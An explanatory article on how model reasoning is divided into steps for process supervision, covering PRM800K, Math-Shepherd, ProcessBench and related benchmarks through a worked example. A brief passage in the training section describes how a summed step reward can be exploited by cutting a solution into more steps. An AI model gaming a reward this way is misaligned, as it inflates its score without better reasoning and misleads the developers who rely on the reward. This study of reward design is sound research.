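# How reasoning is divided into steps for process supervision

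## What counts as a reasoning step, and why process supervision needs one

Process supervision trains or checks a language model using feedback on its intermediate reasoning as well as its final answer. It developed around mathematics problems, where a model writes out its working and a person or another model marks it piece by piece. Outcome supervision takes less work because it marks only the final answer, but a wrong answer shows only that the working contains a mistake, not where it is. Process supervision can locate the mistake to within one step, so somebody first has to decide where each step begins and ends.

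*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using grade-school word problems. Models that learned from final answers and models that learned from worked solutions written by people got about the same share of answers wrong (23.5% against 22.3%). But among solutions with the right answer, reinforcement learning on final answers alone left mistakes in the working of 12.4% at best, against 3.8% for the best process-based method. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on harder problems with a stronger model, and process supervision also produced more correct final answers.

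Both groups trained reward models, which score solutions so that a computer can choose between them or learn from them. An outcome reward model gives one score to the complete solution, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. The model that writes the reasoning is called the policy.

### One sum, cut five ways

Twelve pens cost £3 each, with 25% off. What is the change from £50? Suppose the policy writes:

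1. 12 × 3 = 36
2. 25% of 36 is 9
3. 36 − 9 = 25
4. 50 − 25 = 25

The third line is wrong. 36 − 9 is 27, so the change should be £23. The subtraction in the fourth line is correct, but it uses the wrong price.

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being usually a word or part of one. Count every number, word and sign here as a token, ignore the line breaks, and the solution is a row of 21 tokens. A step is a contiguous piece of that row that receives one label or score. A segmentation is the rule or model that places the boundaries, and what comes out of it is a list of cut positions:

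$$0 = b_0 < b_1 < \dots < b_K = n, \qquad s_k = (y_{b_{k-1}+1}, \dots, y_{b_k})$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens and $s_k$ is the $k$-th of $K$ steps. Cutting by line puts the cuts after tokens 5, 11, 16 and 21. Each of the 20 gaps between tokens may or may not hold a cut, so these 21 tokens allow $2^{20}$ segmentations, a little over a million. The definition allows all of them, though most are not sensible. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) takes advantage of this by letting segments be arbitrary runs of tokens that need not make sense on their own.

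Granularity is how much text one step contains. The table shows where the error label goes at five granularities. The sentence cut assumes that the policy wrote lines 1 and 2 as one sentence and lines 3 and 4 as another. The equation cut ends a step after each equation, so line 2, which has no equals sign, is in the same step as line 3.

| Cut | Steps | Step with the error label | Sound work in the same step |
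|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution | 1 | Everything | Lines 1 and 2 |
| Sentence | 2 | Lines 3 and 4 | The subtraction in line 4 |
| Equation | 3 | Lines 2 and 3 | The discount |
| Line | 4 | Line 3 | The decision to take 9 from 36 |
| Token | 21 | The "25" that ends line 3 | None |

If the whole solution counts as one step, a PRM is just an outcome reward model. Treating each token as a step lets the PRM penalize only the wrong token and not the other twenty, but a token's score is meaningful only in light of everything before it. In this solution, "25" occurs four times and only one of those is the mistake. It is also hard to say what would make some tokens, such as a minus sign, correct.

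Methods therefore tend to estimate token scores indirectly. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), *VinePPO* samples several continuations from a position in the text and counts how many succeed, which takes more computation as the solution gets longer. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) starts with an ordinary PRM's score and estimates how much it would change if a blank replaced each token in turn.

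### What a PRM takes in and returns

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) sets out a standard arrangement. A special marker goes into the text after each step, and the PRM produces a score at each marker:

$$r_k = R(x, s_1, \dots, s_k)$$

where $x$ is the problem. The PRM reads from left to right, so the score depends on the text up to the marker and on nothing after it. Moving a boundary leaves the wording of the solution alone and changes the points at which anyone asks for a verdict.

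The model card for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model from Alibaba's Qwen team, includes a problem in which neighbours put 18 pink plastic flamingos on a lawn, paint a third of them white, then add 18 more pink ones. The model gives the four paragraphs of a solution scores of 1.0, 0.19, 0.98 and 1.0. The second paragraph has six sentences, and the last one counts 18 pink flamingos where there are 12. Because the paragraph gets a single score, the score doesn't show which sentence is wrong. The later paragraphs score almost perfectly, although they build on the false count and the final answer is wrong.

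Views differ on what a step score means, and those high scores look odd on only one of them. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes work on PRMs as a loop in which developers generate labelled data, train a PRM on it, and use the PRM to pick solutions or improve the policy. Step boundaries matter at every stage of this loop, but the first stage, generating labelled data, determines what a score means.

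### Labelling

Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first step with a major mistake, meaning one that is false or that a solver would have to undo to reach the answer. They counted the steps before it as correct and the rest as incorrect, because each label recorded whether all the steps so far were correct. The 1,560 solutions they kept gave 9,856 labels, about six each. Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step positive, negative or neutral, and supervised the PRM only up to the first step containing a mistake. Line 4 of the pens solution comes after the first error, so it is incorrect under Uesato's scheme and has no label under Lightman's. An annotator who judged the line on its own would pass it, since 50 − 25 is 25.

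Human marking is expensive, and sampling can stand in for it. A rollout is a completion sampled from a partial solution to see whether it reaches the right answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MATH-SHEPHERD*, cut a solution off at the end of a step, had a model finish it $N$ times, and compared the answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with the known answer $a^*$. The resulting Monte Carlo label is the success rate:

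$$y_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

A laxer version sets the label to 1 if any rollout succeeds and to 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues trained on this version, with eight rollouts per step. If the model continues the pens solution from line 3, and in two of eight rollouts goes back, corrects the slip and arrives at £23, the success rate is 0.25, but the laxer version labels the false line as correct.

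A Monte Carlo label estimates how likely a step is to lead to a correct final answer, while a human label records whether the step itself is correct. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, call these "value" and "correctness". Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared PRMs trained on different labels, using a benchmark in which the PRM has to find the first error. A PRM trained on 860,000 samples with Monte Carlo labels scored 40.1, and one trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples scored 56.5. Because those two datasets differ in more than their labels, a fairer test kept the 860,000 solutions and replaced the Monte Carlo labels with a language model's verdicts on each step. The score rose to 46.5, so the meaning of the label matters even when the solutions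 stay the same.

Labeling this way also takes more rollouts when the steps are smaller. At eight rollouts per step, the pens solution needs 32 rollouts if divided by line and 168 if divided by token.

### Training

A PRM learns from one prediction per step. The usual loss adds up over the steps of a solution:

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ y_k \log r_k + (1 - y_k) \log (1 - r_k) \right]$$

Zhang and colleagues computed their loss only at the last token of each step, so the PRM received a training signal only at step boundaries. They also discarded every step after the first one labeled incorrect.

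Step boundaries also matter when developers use step scores to train the policy. Training then involves credit assignment, which means working out which parts of a solution caused its success or failure. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, compares a group of solutions to the same problem and gives every token in a solution the same credit. It would penalise all 21 tokens of the pens solution, including those in the correct lines. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes a remedy called *VPPO*, in which a PRM finds the first wrong step of a failed solution and training rewards the text before it and penalises the rest. Under the line cut, lines 1 and 2 earn credit, but under the equation cut, line 2 is penalised along with line 3, so the policy learns to avoid a correct discount calculation.

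Methods also differ in how they assign a step's credit to its tokens. *PAMT* (2026), which trains models for machine translation, divides each step's gain evenly among the step's tokens. A loss of 1 on line 3 would give each of its five tokens −0.2, and the same loss on the second sentence would give each of its ten tokens −0.1. *PDCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) applies the step's full value to every token in it, so if the steps are longer, a loss penalizes more tokens, each by the full amount.

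Step size can also affect the total reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the process reward as a sum of step scores, and warns that process rewards are easier to exploit than outcome rewards if a developer specifies them badly. One way to exploit such a sum is to divide a solution into more steps. With scores between 0 and 1, the pens solution can earn at most 4 when cut by line and 21 when cut by token. Yoon and colleagues start instead from how much each step changes the log-probability the policy gives the right answer. Before discounting and rescaling, those changes add up to the difference between the log-probability at the end of the solution and at its beginning, so cutting the text differently changes how the reward is distributed among steps but not the total.

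### Scoring

The simplest use of a finished PRM is best-of-N: sample N solutions and keep the one the reward model scores highest. On recent school and competition exams, with 100 samples per question, Lightman and colleagues' PRM picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, their outcome reward model 63.8%, and a majority vote 61.3%. (The two reward models had different training data, so the size of that gap is only a rough guide. A smaller experiment with matched data also favoured process supervision.)

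Best-of-N needs one score per solution, but a PRM gives one per step. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores to estimate the probability that every step is correct, while Wang and colleagues took the lowest score. The product depends heavily on the number of steps. If a PRM gives 0.95 to every step of a flawless solution, the product is 0.81 for four steps and 0.34 for twenty-one. Among equally good candidates, best-of-N therefore picks the one with fewer line breaks. The minimum is less sensitive to the number of steps, although each extra step is still another chance of a low score.

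### What a good step would be

A step should therefore make sense by itself, be something a marker can call right or wrong, contain a decision worth marking, and take little effort to label.

*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) nearly specifies the first two in a prompt for a model that writes reasoning one step at a time. Each step must make exactly one inference, state something new, run to two or three sentences at most, and rely only on values already written down. Line 3 of the pens solution meets all these requirements. But the same paper calls for single-sentence steps in a reading-comprehension pilot, so the right size seems to vary with the task. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) has the policy put tags around each self-contained step as it writes.

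Whether a step contains a real decision is a separate matter, and two measurements of the policy's uncertainty bear on it. Confidence is the probability the policy gave to the token it produced. Entropy is how widely it spread its probability over all the possible next tokens:

$$\text{confidence}_i = p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}), \qquad H_i = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<i}) \log_2 p(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Suppose that after "36 − 9 =" the policy gives 27 a probability of 0.6 and 25 a probability of 0.4. Its confidence is 0.6 if it writes 27 and 0.4 if it writes 25, but the entropy is 0.97 bits either way.

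Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, found that a model's confidence is especially high at line breaks, which suggests that little is decided there. They prefer to cut where confidence is low. In the pens solution, such a cut would fall right where the slip occurs, and the step would end with "36 − 9 =", which no annotator could call true or false. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, make a similar complaint, that these cuts often split steps between equations, and add that the method needs access to the model's internals.

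Some methods choose step boundaries that are easy to compute. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cuts by a token budget, which works on any text but can split a phrase. With a budget of eight tokens, the first step of the pens solution would end at "25% of". *ExpRL* (2026) cuts at the heading marks that its base model already tends to write, which is just as easy and fits the meaning better. But the number of headings collapsed during one training run, apparently because that run also clipped the length of the responses, so boundaries that depend on how a model tends to write can shift when its writing changes.

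Belkhiter and colleagues found no agreed definition of a step in the literature, so they split solutions at line breaks because most others had. DeepSeek has cited the lack of a definition as an argument against PRMs in general. Splitting at line breaks works well on the pens problem, but only because the policy put one calculation on each line. If it had written all four calculations on a single line, the same rule would have treated the whole solution as one step.

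## PRM800K and its successors: one line of text as one step

The practice of splitting solutions at line breaks came from how the solutions were already laid out. Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with worked solutions. Their policy learned the format of those solutions, either by training on them or from five examples in its prompt. It already wrote its answers in short lines, many with a single calculation, so the researchers defined each line as a step and expected the final answer on the last line.

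Each line was then treated as one action in reinforcement learning, and the PRM scored it by predicting the word "correct" or "incorrect" after it. In one training method, the policy generated 96 candidates for the next line and continued from the one with the highest PRM score, for at most 15 lines. Choosing line by line at test time worked slightly worse than choosing among complete solutions. With the PRM, it raised the share of wrong final answers by about one percentage point. The first author looked through the failures and found that all the candidates for a line often contained the same mistake.

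When a training solution was wrong, two people marking it agreed on the first bad line 92% of the time. Mistakes were harder to identify in solutions that reached the right answer. Raters agreed 87% of the time on whether such a solution was sound throughout, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was only 0.34. In one problem about catching fish, splitting the solution at line breaks turned a blank line before the final answer into a step. An annotator marked that step as the first mistake, although Uesato and colleagues thought the solution was correct.

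### PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues moved to MATH, a set of harder competition problems whose solutions were laid out less conveniently for splitting into steps. The sample MATH solution that Uesato and colleagues reprint is one paragraph of sixteen sentences, so a rule that cuts at newlines would make it a single step.

To make steps easy to separate, Lightman and colleagues trained their model to write each step on its own line. They prompted a base version of GPT-4 with a few examples to produce solutions to MATH problems in this format, kept the solutions with the right answer, and fine-tuned the model on them for a single pass. The fine-tuning was meant to teach the format, not new skills.

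Human labelers then rated each line as positive, negative or neutral. They knew the final answer but had no worked solution, so that they would not favour one route. The paper defines "neutral" in two ways. In the main text, it covers ambiguous lines, such as those that are subtly misleading or those that are technically valid but a poor idea. In the labelling instructions, a neutral line is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive line must also make progress. By the second definition, the line "Each pen costs £3" in the pens solution would be neutral, and it may not need to be a step at all.

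In the first phase of labeling for PRM800K, which supplied about 5% of the labels, labelers rated several candidates for each next line and could write their own if all were bad. They often got stuck in long runs of neutral lines, which were reasonable but barely advanced the solution. In the second phase, the model generated complete solutions beforehand, and the labeler stopped at the first negative line.

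Labeling stopped at the first mistake for two reasons. First, when there is no final answer to check, judging a solution already means looking for its first mistake, so marking the location adds little work. Second, stopping there kept the comparison with outcome supervision fair. Both kinds of feedback show whether a solution contains a mistake, and process supervision adds only the location of the first one. Labels on later lines would have given process supervision a larger advantage.

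The full PRM800K collection has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Excluding labels from quality checks and unfinished work leaves about 800,000, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or roughly eleven labelled lines per solution. Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions to label that were wrong but that their current PRM rated highly, because those expose the PRM's mistakes. Only 14% of the collected solutions reach the right answer, but 73% of the labelled lines are correct.

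The PRM trained on PRM800K picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, choosing from 1,860 solutions to each. Treating neutral lines as bad instead of good lowered the figure only to 77.4%. The result is good evidence for process supervision, but not that lines work better than other kinds of step, since every PRM in the paper used lines as steps.

### How later models took over the line

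*Math-Shepherd* replaced human labels with rollouts but still treated each line as a step. It sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two models, removed duplicates, and labelled the steps of about 440,000 solutions. It also dropped the neutral label because using two classes instead of three made little difference.

Each step in the Math-Shepherd format starts with a label such as "Step 1:" and ends with a tag of two Cyrillic letters and a newline. At the tag, the PRM scores the step by comparing the probability of a plus sign with that of a minus sign. The page for *math-shepherd-mistral-7b-prm* on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, gives an example about selling duck eggs. A correct four-step solution scores above 0.99 at every tag. If 9 × 2 is given as 17 in the last step, that step's score drops to 0.024 and the other three stay the same. The first step only repeats that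 the ducks lay 16 eggs a day. It contains no reasoning, but it still gets a score, and labeling it would take eight rollouts.

The step boundaries also determined when the policy received its rewards. *Math-Shepherd* trained Mistral-7B with a reward at the end of each step, which raised its accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when the rewards came from an outcome model. According to its Hugging Face page, the trained policy also writes the Cyrillic tag used in the labelling data.

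The Qwen team switched to double line breaks, separating steps with a blank line. It recommends this separator for solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, its own math model, so the rule depends on how one model formats its solutions. The user inserts a reserved token after each step, and the PRM's score for that step is the probability that the token belongs to the positive class. *Qwen2.5 Math 7B SHARP Step*, another open PRM on Hugging Face, uses the same arrangement.

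| PRM | Where a step ends | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Newline | The word predicted after the step |
| Lightman and colleagues | Newline | The label predicted after the step's last token |
| *Math-Shepherd* | Cyrillic tag and newline | Plus against minus at the tag |
| Qwen | Double line break | The reserved token after the step |
| *SHARP Step* | Double line break | The reserved token after the step |

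Shared datasets and software helped the convention spread. OpenR's *Supervised Training for PRMs* describes training on PRM800K, *Math-Shepherd*'s data and a third set, all of which contain solutions already divided into steps. The PRM trainer described in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* takes a list of steps with one label each. Anyone who trains a PRM this way adopts step boundaries that someone else chose, without having to think about them.

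### The pens solution under each rule

Some projects use other simple rules. *PACR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) rewards a policy for steps that raise its own probability of the right answer. It starts a new step at a newline or at a full stop followed by a space, and joins any fragment shorter than five tokens to the step before it. Requiring a space avoids splitting decimals such as 2.25, but the rule would still split a sentence after an abbreviation such as "approx."

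The pens solution has four lines, separated by single line breaks, and no full stops. The mistake is in line 3, which gives 36 − 9 as 25.

| Rule | Steps | Text that gets the error label |
|---|---|---|
| Single newline | 4 | Line 3 |
| Double newline | 1 | Everything |
| Full stop and space | 1 | Everything |
| Newline or full stop, short fragments joined | 4 | Line 3 |
| "Step 1:" labels | However many the policy numbers | The numbered step containing line 3 |
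| Every 8 tokens | 3 | "36 is 9" and line 3 |
| Every 2,048 tokens | 1 | Everything |

Small changes in layout would alter most of these rows. With a blank line between calculations, the double-newline rule would also give four steps. If the policy wrote the same four calculations as sentences in one paragraph, the single-newline rule would give one step, while the rule in *PACR* would still give four. Splitting after a fixed number of tokens is predictable because it doesn't depend on layout, but a boundary falls at the end of a thought only by chance. With the "Step 1:" format, the policy decides where each step begins, so the division is only as good as the policy's numbering.

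### When a line is a poor step

Splitting solutions at newlines worked for Lightman and colleagues because they had trained the policy to write meaningful lines. Still, a line did not always contain a whole step. In one of their showcase solutions, which simplifies a trigonometric expression, eleven lines begin with "I get", and each gives the result of a move announced in the previous line, such as finding a common denominator. A human can rate the announcement as a sensible plan and the result as right or wrong, so the split does little harm beyond doubling the number of labels.

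Without that training, the split can leave a step that nobody can rate. Many models put blank lines around an equation. If the policy writes "The discounted price is", then a blank line, then "36 − 9 = 25", the first step is half a sentence, so it is neither true nor false. A rollout would still give it a label, because rollouts can start from any point in the solution.

Lists cause a different problem. Suppose the policy writes one bullet point for each reading of the discount, with the 25% taken off each pen in one and off the total in the other. The bullets are alternatives, so an error in the first doesn't necessarily make the second wrong. A PRM trained only on labels up to the first error has had few examples of correct work after a mistake, so it may mark down the second bullet even when it is correct.

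Splitting code at newlines can make steps too small or too large. A program for the pens problem could put one calculation on each line, which would suit the single-newline rule. If the program has a loop or a condition, though, some lines will hold only "else:" or a closing bracket. Splitting at double newlines avoids those fragments, but programmers tend to leave blank lines between whole functions, so a step may then contain dozens of decisions.

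A model can also repeat a line without adding any reasoning, and each repetition counts as a step. Uesato and colleagues reprint a solution from a model trained only on final answers. The solution repeats several times that there are 3 boys and so 3 times as many girls as boys, before reaching the correct total.

### A defence of line breaks, and a test

Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, give one of the few explicit justifications for splitting at line breaks. They wanted to know whether good solutions spread the model's uncertainty evenly. They averaged the token entropy in each step, then calculated the variance of these averages across the solution, after rescaling, and counted the sudden jumps between neighbouring steps. They defined a jump as a change more than three standard deviations from the mean change.

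They sampled five solutions per problem and used each measure to pick one. Solutions with few jumps and high variance tended to be correct. On the 2025 AIME, a competition exam, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 53% when they picked the solution with the fewest jumps and 27% when they picked the one with the most.

Gwak and colleagues split reasoning at double line breaks, arguing that PRM800K's human annotation suggests paragraph boundaries often match the move from one subgoal to the next. This infers too much from the dataset, because its labelers rated lines that were already separate and didn't decide where each should end. The model that wrote the solutions had also been trained to put each step on its own line, whereas Gwak and colleagues applied their rule to existing reasoning models without that training.

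Their robustness checks are more useful, though less reassuring than they suggest. They repeated the analysis with two other cuts, using three models and three exams, giving nine comparisons for each measure.

With a new step every 2,048 tokens, high variance still went with higher accuracy in eight of the nine comparisons. But in all nine, picking solutions with the fewest jumps gave the same accuracy as picking those with the most. These ties probably arise because a solution of 22,528 tokens or fewer has at most 11 steps, too few to register a jump. Among $n$ changes, none can lie more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations from the mean, so a jump, which must lie more than three from the mean, requires at least 11 changes and therefore 12 steps. Gwak and colleagues count the ties as consistent with their finding, since they require only that solutions with many jumps do no better.

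The other method of dividing the text started a new step at words such as "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively". Fewer jumps went with higher accuracy in seven of nine comparisons. High variance went with higher accuracy in four, lower accuracy in three and the same accuracy in two, so the finding about variance seems to depend on where the step boundaries are. The exams are so small that one problem can move a score by about three points, and some of these differences are no bigger than that.

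Checks of this kind can show, at most, that a statistic holds when the step boundaries change. Gwak and colleagues didn't label any steps or train a PRM on the different divisions, so their results don't show whether a paragraph is a good unit for labeling or training.

### What developers use now

Line breaks are still the usual way to separate steps. Zhang and colleagues split their training solutions at double line breaks in 2025, and *TRACES* still used line breaks in 2026. Methods that split steps differently also tend to use rules that a short script can apply. *PACR* splits at full stops, and two other training methods used token budgets and heading marks in 2026.

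The move from single to double line breaks has made the convention look more stable than it is. Gwak and colleagues say their double breaks follow Lightman and colleagues, whose policy learned to separate steps with newlines. But a step in PRM800K is typically a sentence or one equation, while a step in Qwen's flamingo example is a paragraph of up to six sentences.

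## ProcessBench: how step boundaries affect the search for the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a worked solution to a maths problem. It contains 3,400 solutions generated by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Of these, 400 are to grade-school problems from GSM8K, and 1,000 each are to mostly competition-level problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The comparison of PRMs trained on Monte Carlo and human labels used this benchmark.

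Given a solution with steps $s_0, \dots, s_{n-1}$, the model under test returns the index of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. In the pens solution, the first error is in line 3, which gives 36 − 9 as 25. The right answer is 2 because the index starts at zero.

A step counts as wrong if it contains a bad calculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept, or a gap in the justification that affects whether the solution is valid. Annotators could also use their own judgement. ProcessBench doesn't evaluate steps after the first error because it is debatable whether they should count as correct. For example, if a solution finds x = 2 when x is 3, the algebra that follows can be valid but still rely on the wrong value.

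One sample problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. The third paragraph of the solution introduces the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and uses it to turn cos 208° into cos(−28°). The label, 2, covers both the false identity and its use.

### Evening out the steps before annotation

The solutions originally had very uneven steps. Some models inserted blank lines so often that many steps were short and logically incomplete, while others used so few that one paragraph held several pieces of reasoning. Zheng and colleagues thought annotators would struggle to apply one standard to both, so they replaced every line break with a space and asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to insert blank lines between steps without changing the content.

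Qwen changed the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, so the researchers removed any solution whose final answer had changed. That check would miss a changed calculation that left the final answer the same, but this does little harm because the annotators labeled the reformatted text.

More importantly, one model's paragraph divisions became the steps for the whole benchmark. Nobody annotated the original layouts for comparison, so the paper doesn't show how much the reformatting changed agreement or scores. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) still used the method to prepare training data from long reasoning traces, where splitting at blank lines produces too many steps.

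### Annotation and agreement

The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and passed an exam before they started. They still hesitated over the harder problems, so the researchers gave them reference solutions, which PRM800K's labelers did not have. Three experts marked each solution. If they disagreed, more experts joined until three gave the same answer, and the researchers discarded the solution if no three of five experts agreed. They discarded about 30% of solutions overall.

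| Subset | Average steps, faulty solutions | First three experts agreed, faulty | First three experts agreed, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.3 | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 6.8 | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.9 | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 8.6 | 47.8% | 80.1% |

These percentages cover only the solutions that were kept, so agreement across all the solutions the experts marked was lower. Experts agree on a faulty solution only if they mark the same step as the first error, so more steps give them more ways to disagree. But the problems also get harder down the table. Omni-MATH has slightly fewer steps than OlympiadBench and lower agreement, so the number of steps can't be the only cause of disagreement.

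The experts also found errors in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that reached the right final answer, and in 51.8% of such solutions in Omni-MATH. This is a problem for Monte Carlo labels, which depend only on final answers.

### The score

ProcessBench measures accuracy separately on erroneous solutions ($a_e$) and correct ones ($a_c$), then takes the harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}$$

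A model that always answers −1 gets every correct solution right and every erroneous one wrong, so its F1 is zero. A model gets no credit for naming a step next to the one with the first error. A PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K accepted 87.3% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions but found the first error in only 35.7% of the erroneous ones, for an F1 of 50.7. The overall score is the average F1 across the four subsets.

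The index predicted by a PRM is the position of the first step it labels incorrect. Some PRMs give scores with no natural cutoff between correct and incorrect. For those, ProcessBench uses the threshold that gave the best F1 on GSM8K and keeps it for the harder subsets.

### What merging and splitting do to the answer

Merging lines 2 and 3 of the pens solution moves the mistake from the third of four steps to the second of three. Steps are numbered from 0, so the correct answer changes from 2 to 1. A verifier that still outputs 2 now selects "50 − 25 = 25" and gets no credit, although the solution's text is the same.

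In general, the right answer is the number of cuts before the token where the mistake occurs. If that token is number $t$ and the cuts are at $b_1, b_2, \dots$, then

$$i = \#\{k : 0 < b_k < t\}$$

The false "25" is token 16, and the line cuts fall after tokens 5, 11, 16 and 21. Two of these cuts come before token 16, so $i = 2$. Merging lines 2 and 3 removes the cut after token 11 and lowers $i$ to 1. Merging lines 3 and 4 would leave $i$ at 2, because the removed cut comes after the mistake.

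Fewer steps also make guessing easier. With $n$ steps there are $n+1$ possible answers, so a random guess is right 20% of the time with four steps and 25% with three. A guesser can do slightly better by adjusting how often it answers −1. Suppose it does so with probability $p$ and otherwise picks a step at random. Then $a_c = p$ and $a_e = (1-p)/n$. F1 is highest when $p = 1/(1+\sqrt{n})$, which gives

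$$F_1 = \frac{2}{(1+\sqrt{n})^2}$$

The table applies this to the five cuts of the pens solution. The equation cut is the one that merges lines 2 and 3.

| Cut | Steps | Right answer | Tokens in the faulty step | Best F1 by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution | 1 | 0 | 21 | 50 |
| Sentence | 2 | 1 | 10 | 34 |
| Equation | 3 | 1 | 11 | 27 |
| Line | 4 | 2 | 5 | 22 |
| Token | 21 | 15 | 1 | 6 |

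With nine steps, about the OlympiadBench average, the best guesser would get 12.5. The weakest PRM in the original tests scored 13.8 there, so it was hardly better than guessing. (The formula assumes that the mistake is equally likely to be in any step. ProcessBench errors tend to come early, and a guesser who knew that could do better.)

With coarse steps, a verifier can also get credit for a wrong diagnosis. It might reject the merged step because it miscalculates the discount, 25% of 36, which is correctly given as 9. The actual error is in the subtraction, but the verifier gets full marks because both calculations are in the same step. If they had been separate steps, it would have answered 1, the discount step, and been marked wrong.

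More steps also mean more chances of a false alarm. If a PRM wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently of each other, it passes 92% of correct four-step solutions but only 77% of those with thirteen steps. This calculation assumes that the 2% rate stays the same for longer steps, which is doubtful because longer steps contain more to misjudge. To find the first error in a faulty solution, the PRM also has to accept every step before it.

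In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that use tools, the strongest model labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8% of the time. This is probably partly because finding the first error also requires getting the earlier steps right. The paper suggests another cause: an early mistake leads to others, which makes the source of the errors hard to identify.

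### PRMBench and DeltaBench

For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) used the existing line divisions in PRM800K solutions as step boundaries. They took fully correct solutions and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain particular kinds of error, including redundant steps and circular reasoning. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. People checked a tenth of the cases and judged over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

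PRMBench solutions average 13.4 steps, and the first error is at step 7.8 on average. ProcessBench's MATH solutions answer problems from the same collection but average only six or seven steps. This suggests that one ProcessBench paragraph holds about as much as two PRM800K lines, though the comparison is rough because different models wrote the two sets and GPT-4o's edits may add steps. PRMBench also scores the labels on all the steps, not just the location of the first error. The best of 25 models scored 68.8, against 83.8 for people.

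*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses much larger units. Its benchmark, DeltaBench, has 1,236 long reasoning traces from models such as DeepSeek-R1, averaging 4,418 tokens. Splitting these at blank lines gave annotators too many pieces, many of them trivial. GPT-4 therefore grouped the pieces into sections, each covering one subtask, and any section with more than 50 pieces was split again. A trace has 16 sections on average, or roughly 276 tokens per section, which is about thirteen times the length of the whole pens solution.

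Annotators also recorded the first wrong piece inside each faulty section, but the main score measures only how well a model finds all the faulty sections. In early 2025, GPT-4-turbo did best, with an F1 of 40.8, while the best PRM got 29.2. Annotation cost about $15 per trace.

| Benchmark | One unit | What set the boundaries | Average units | What the model must find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | Paragraph | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 5 to 9, by subset | The first error, or none |
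| PRMBench | Line | PRM800K's format, with GPT-4o's edits | 13.4 | Every faulty step |
| DeltaBench | Section | Blank lines, then GPT-4 | 16 | Every faulty section |

### The missing experiment

The obvious experiment is to divide the same solutions into steps in several ways, have experts annotate each version, and compare agreement and first-error scores. No benchmark or re-annotation from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this.

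The closest test of how step boundaries affect the search is *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which kept ProcessBench's paragraphs but changed how much a model checked at once. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 35.9 on OlympiadBench when it judged the whole solution in one pass, and 65.2 when it judged one paragraph at a time, with the earlier paragraphs as context, and stopped at the first it rejected. Judging by paragraph, it found more of the errors (55.0% against 22.4%) but passed fewer correct solutions (79.9% against 90.0%). The method doesn't always help. For example, Llama-3.3-70B scored 78.6 on GSM8K either way.

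Fang and colleagues also tried smaller units on an artificial task in which a solution repeatedly adds neighbouring numbers until only one number remains. Starting from eight numbers, this takes 28 additions. Checking the additions one at a time raised Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's score from 49.5 to 98.1. These results are good reasons to have a verifier read in small pieces, though this takes more model calls. They don't show what happens when the step boundaries move, because the correct answers were the same in both conditions.

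Some newer verifiers search for errors in finer units than the ones they report. *FaithSieve* (2026) breaks each coarse step of a proof into substeps, checks those, and maps the result back to the original step. According to the paper, the system loses key evidence without this division. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides only doubtful steps. If a step seems to follow from the text before it but doesn't support the step after it, the method splits both steps into smaller units and checks again. In the pens solution, this could separate a correct discount from a wrong subtraction without splitting every step.

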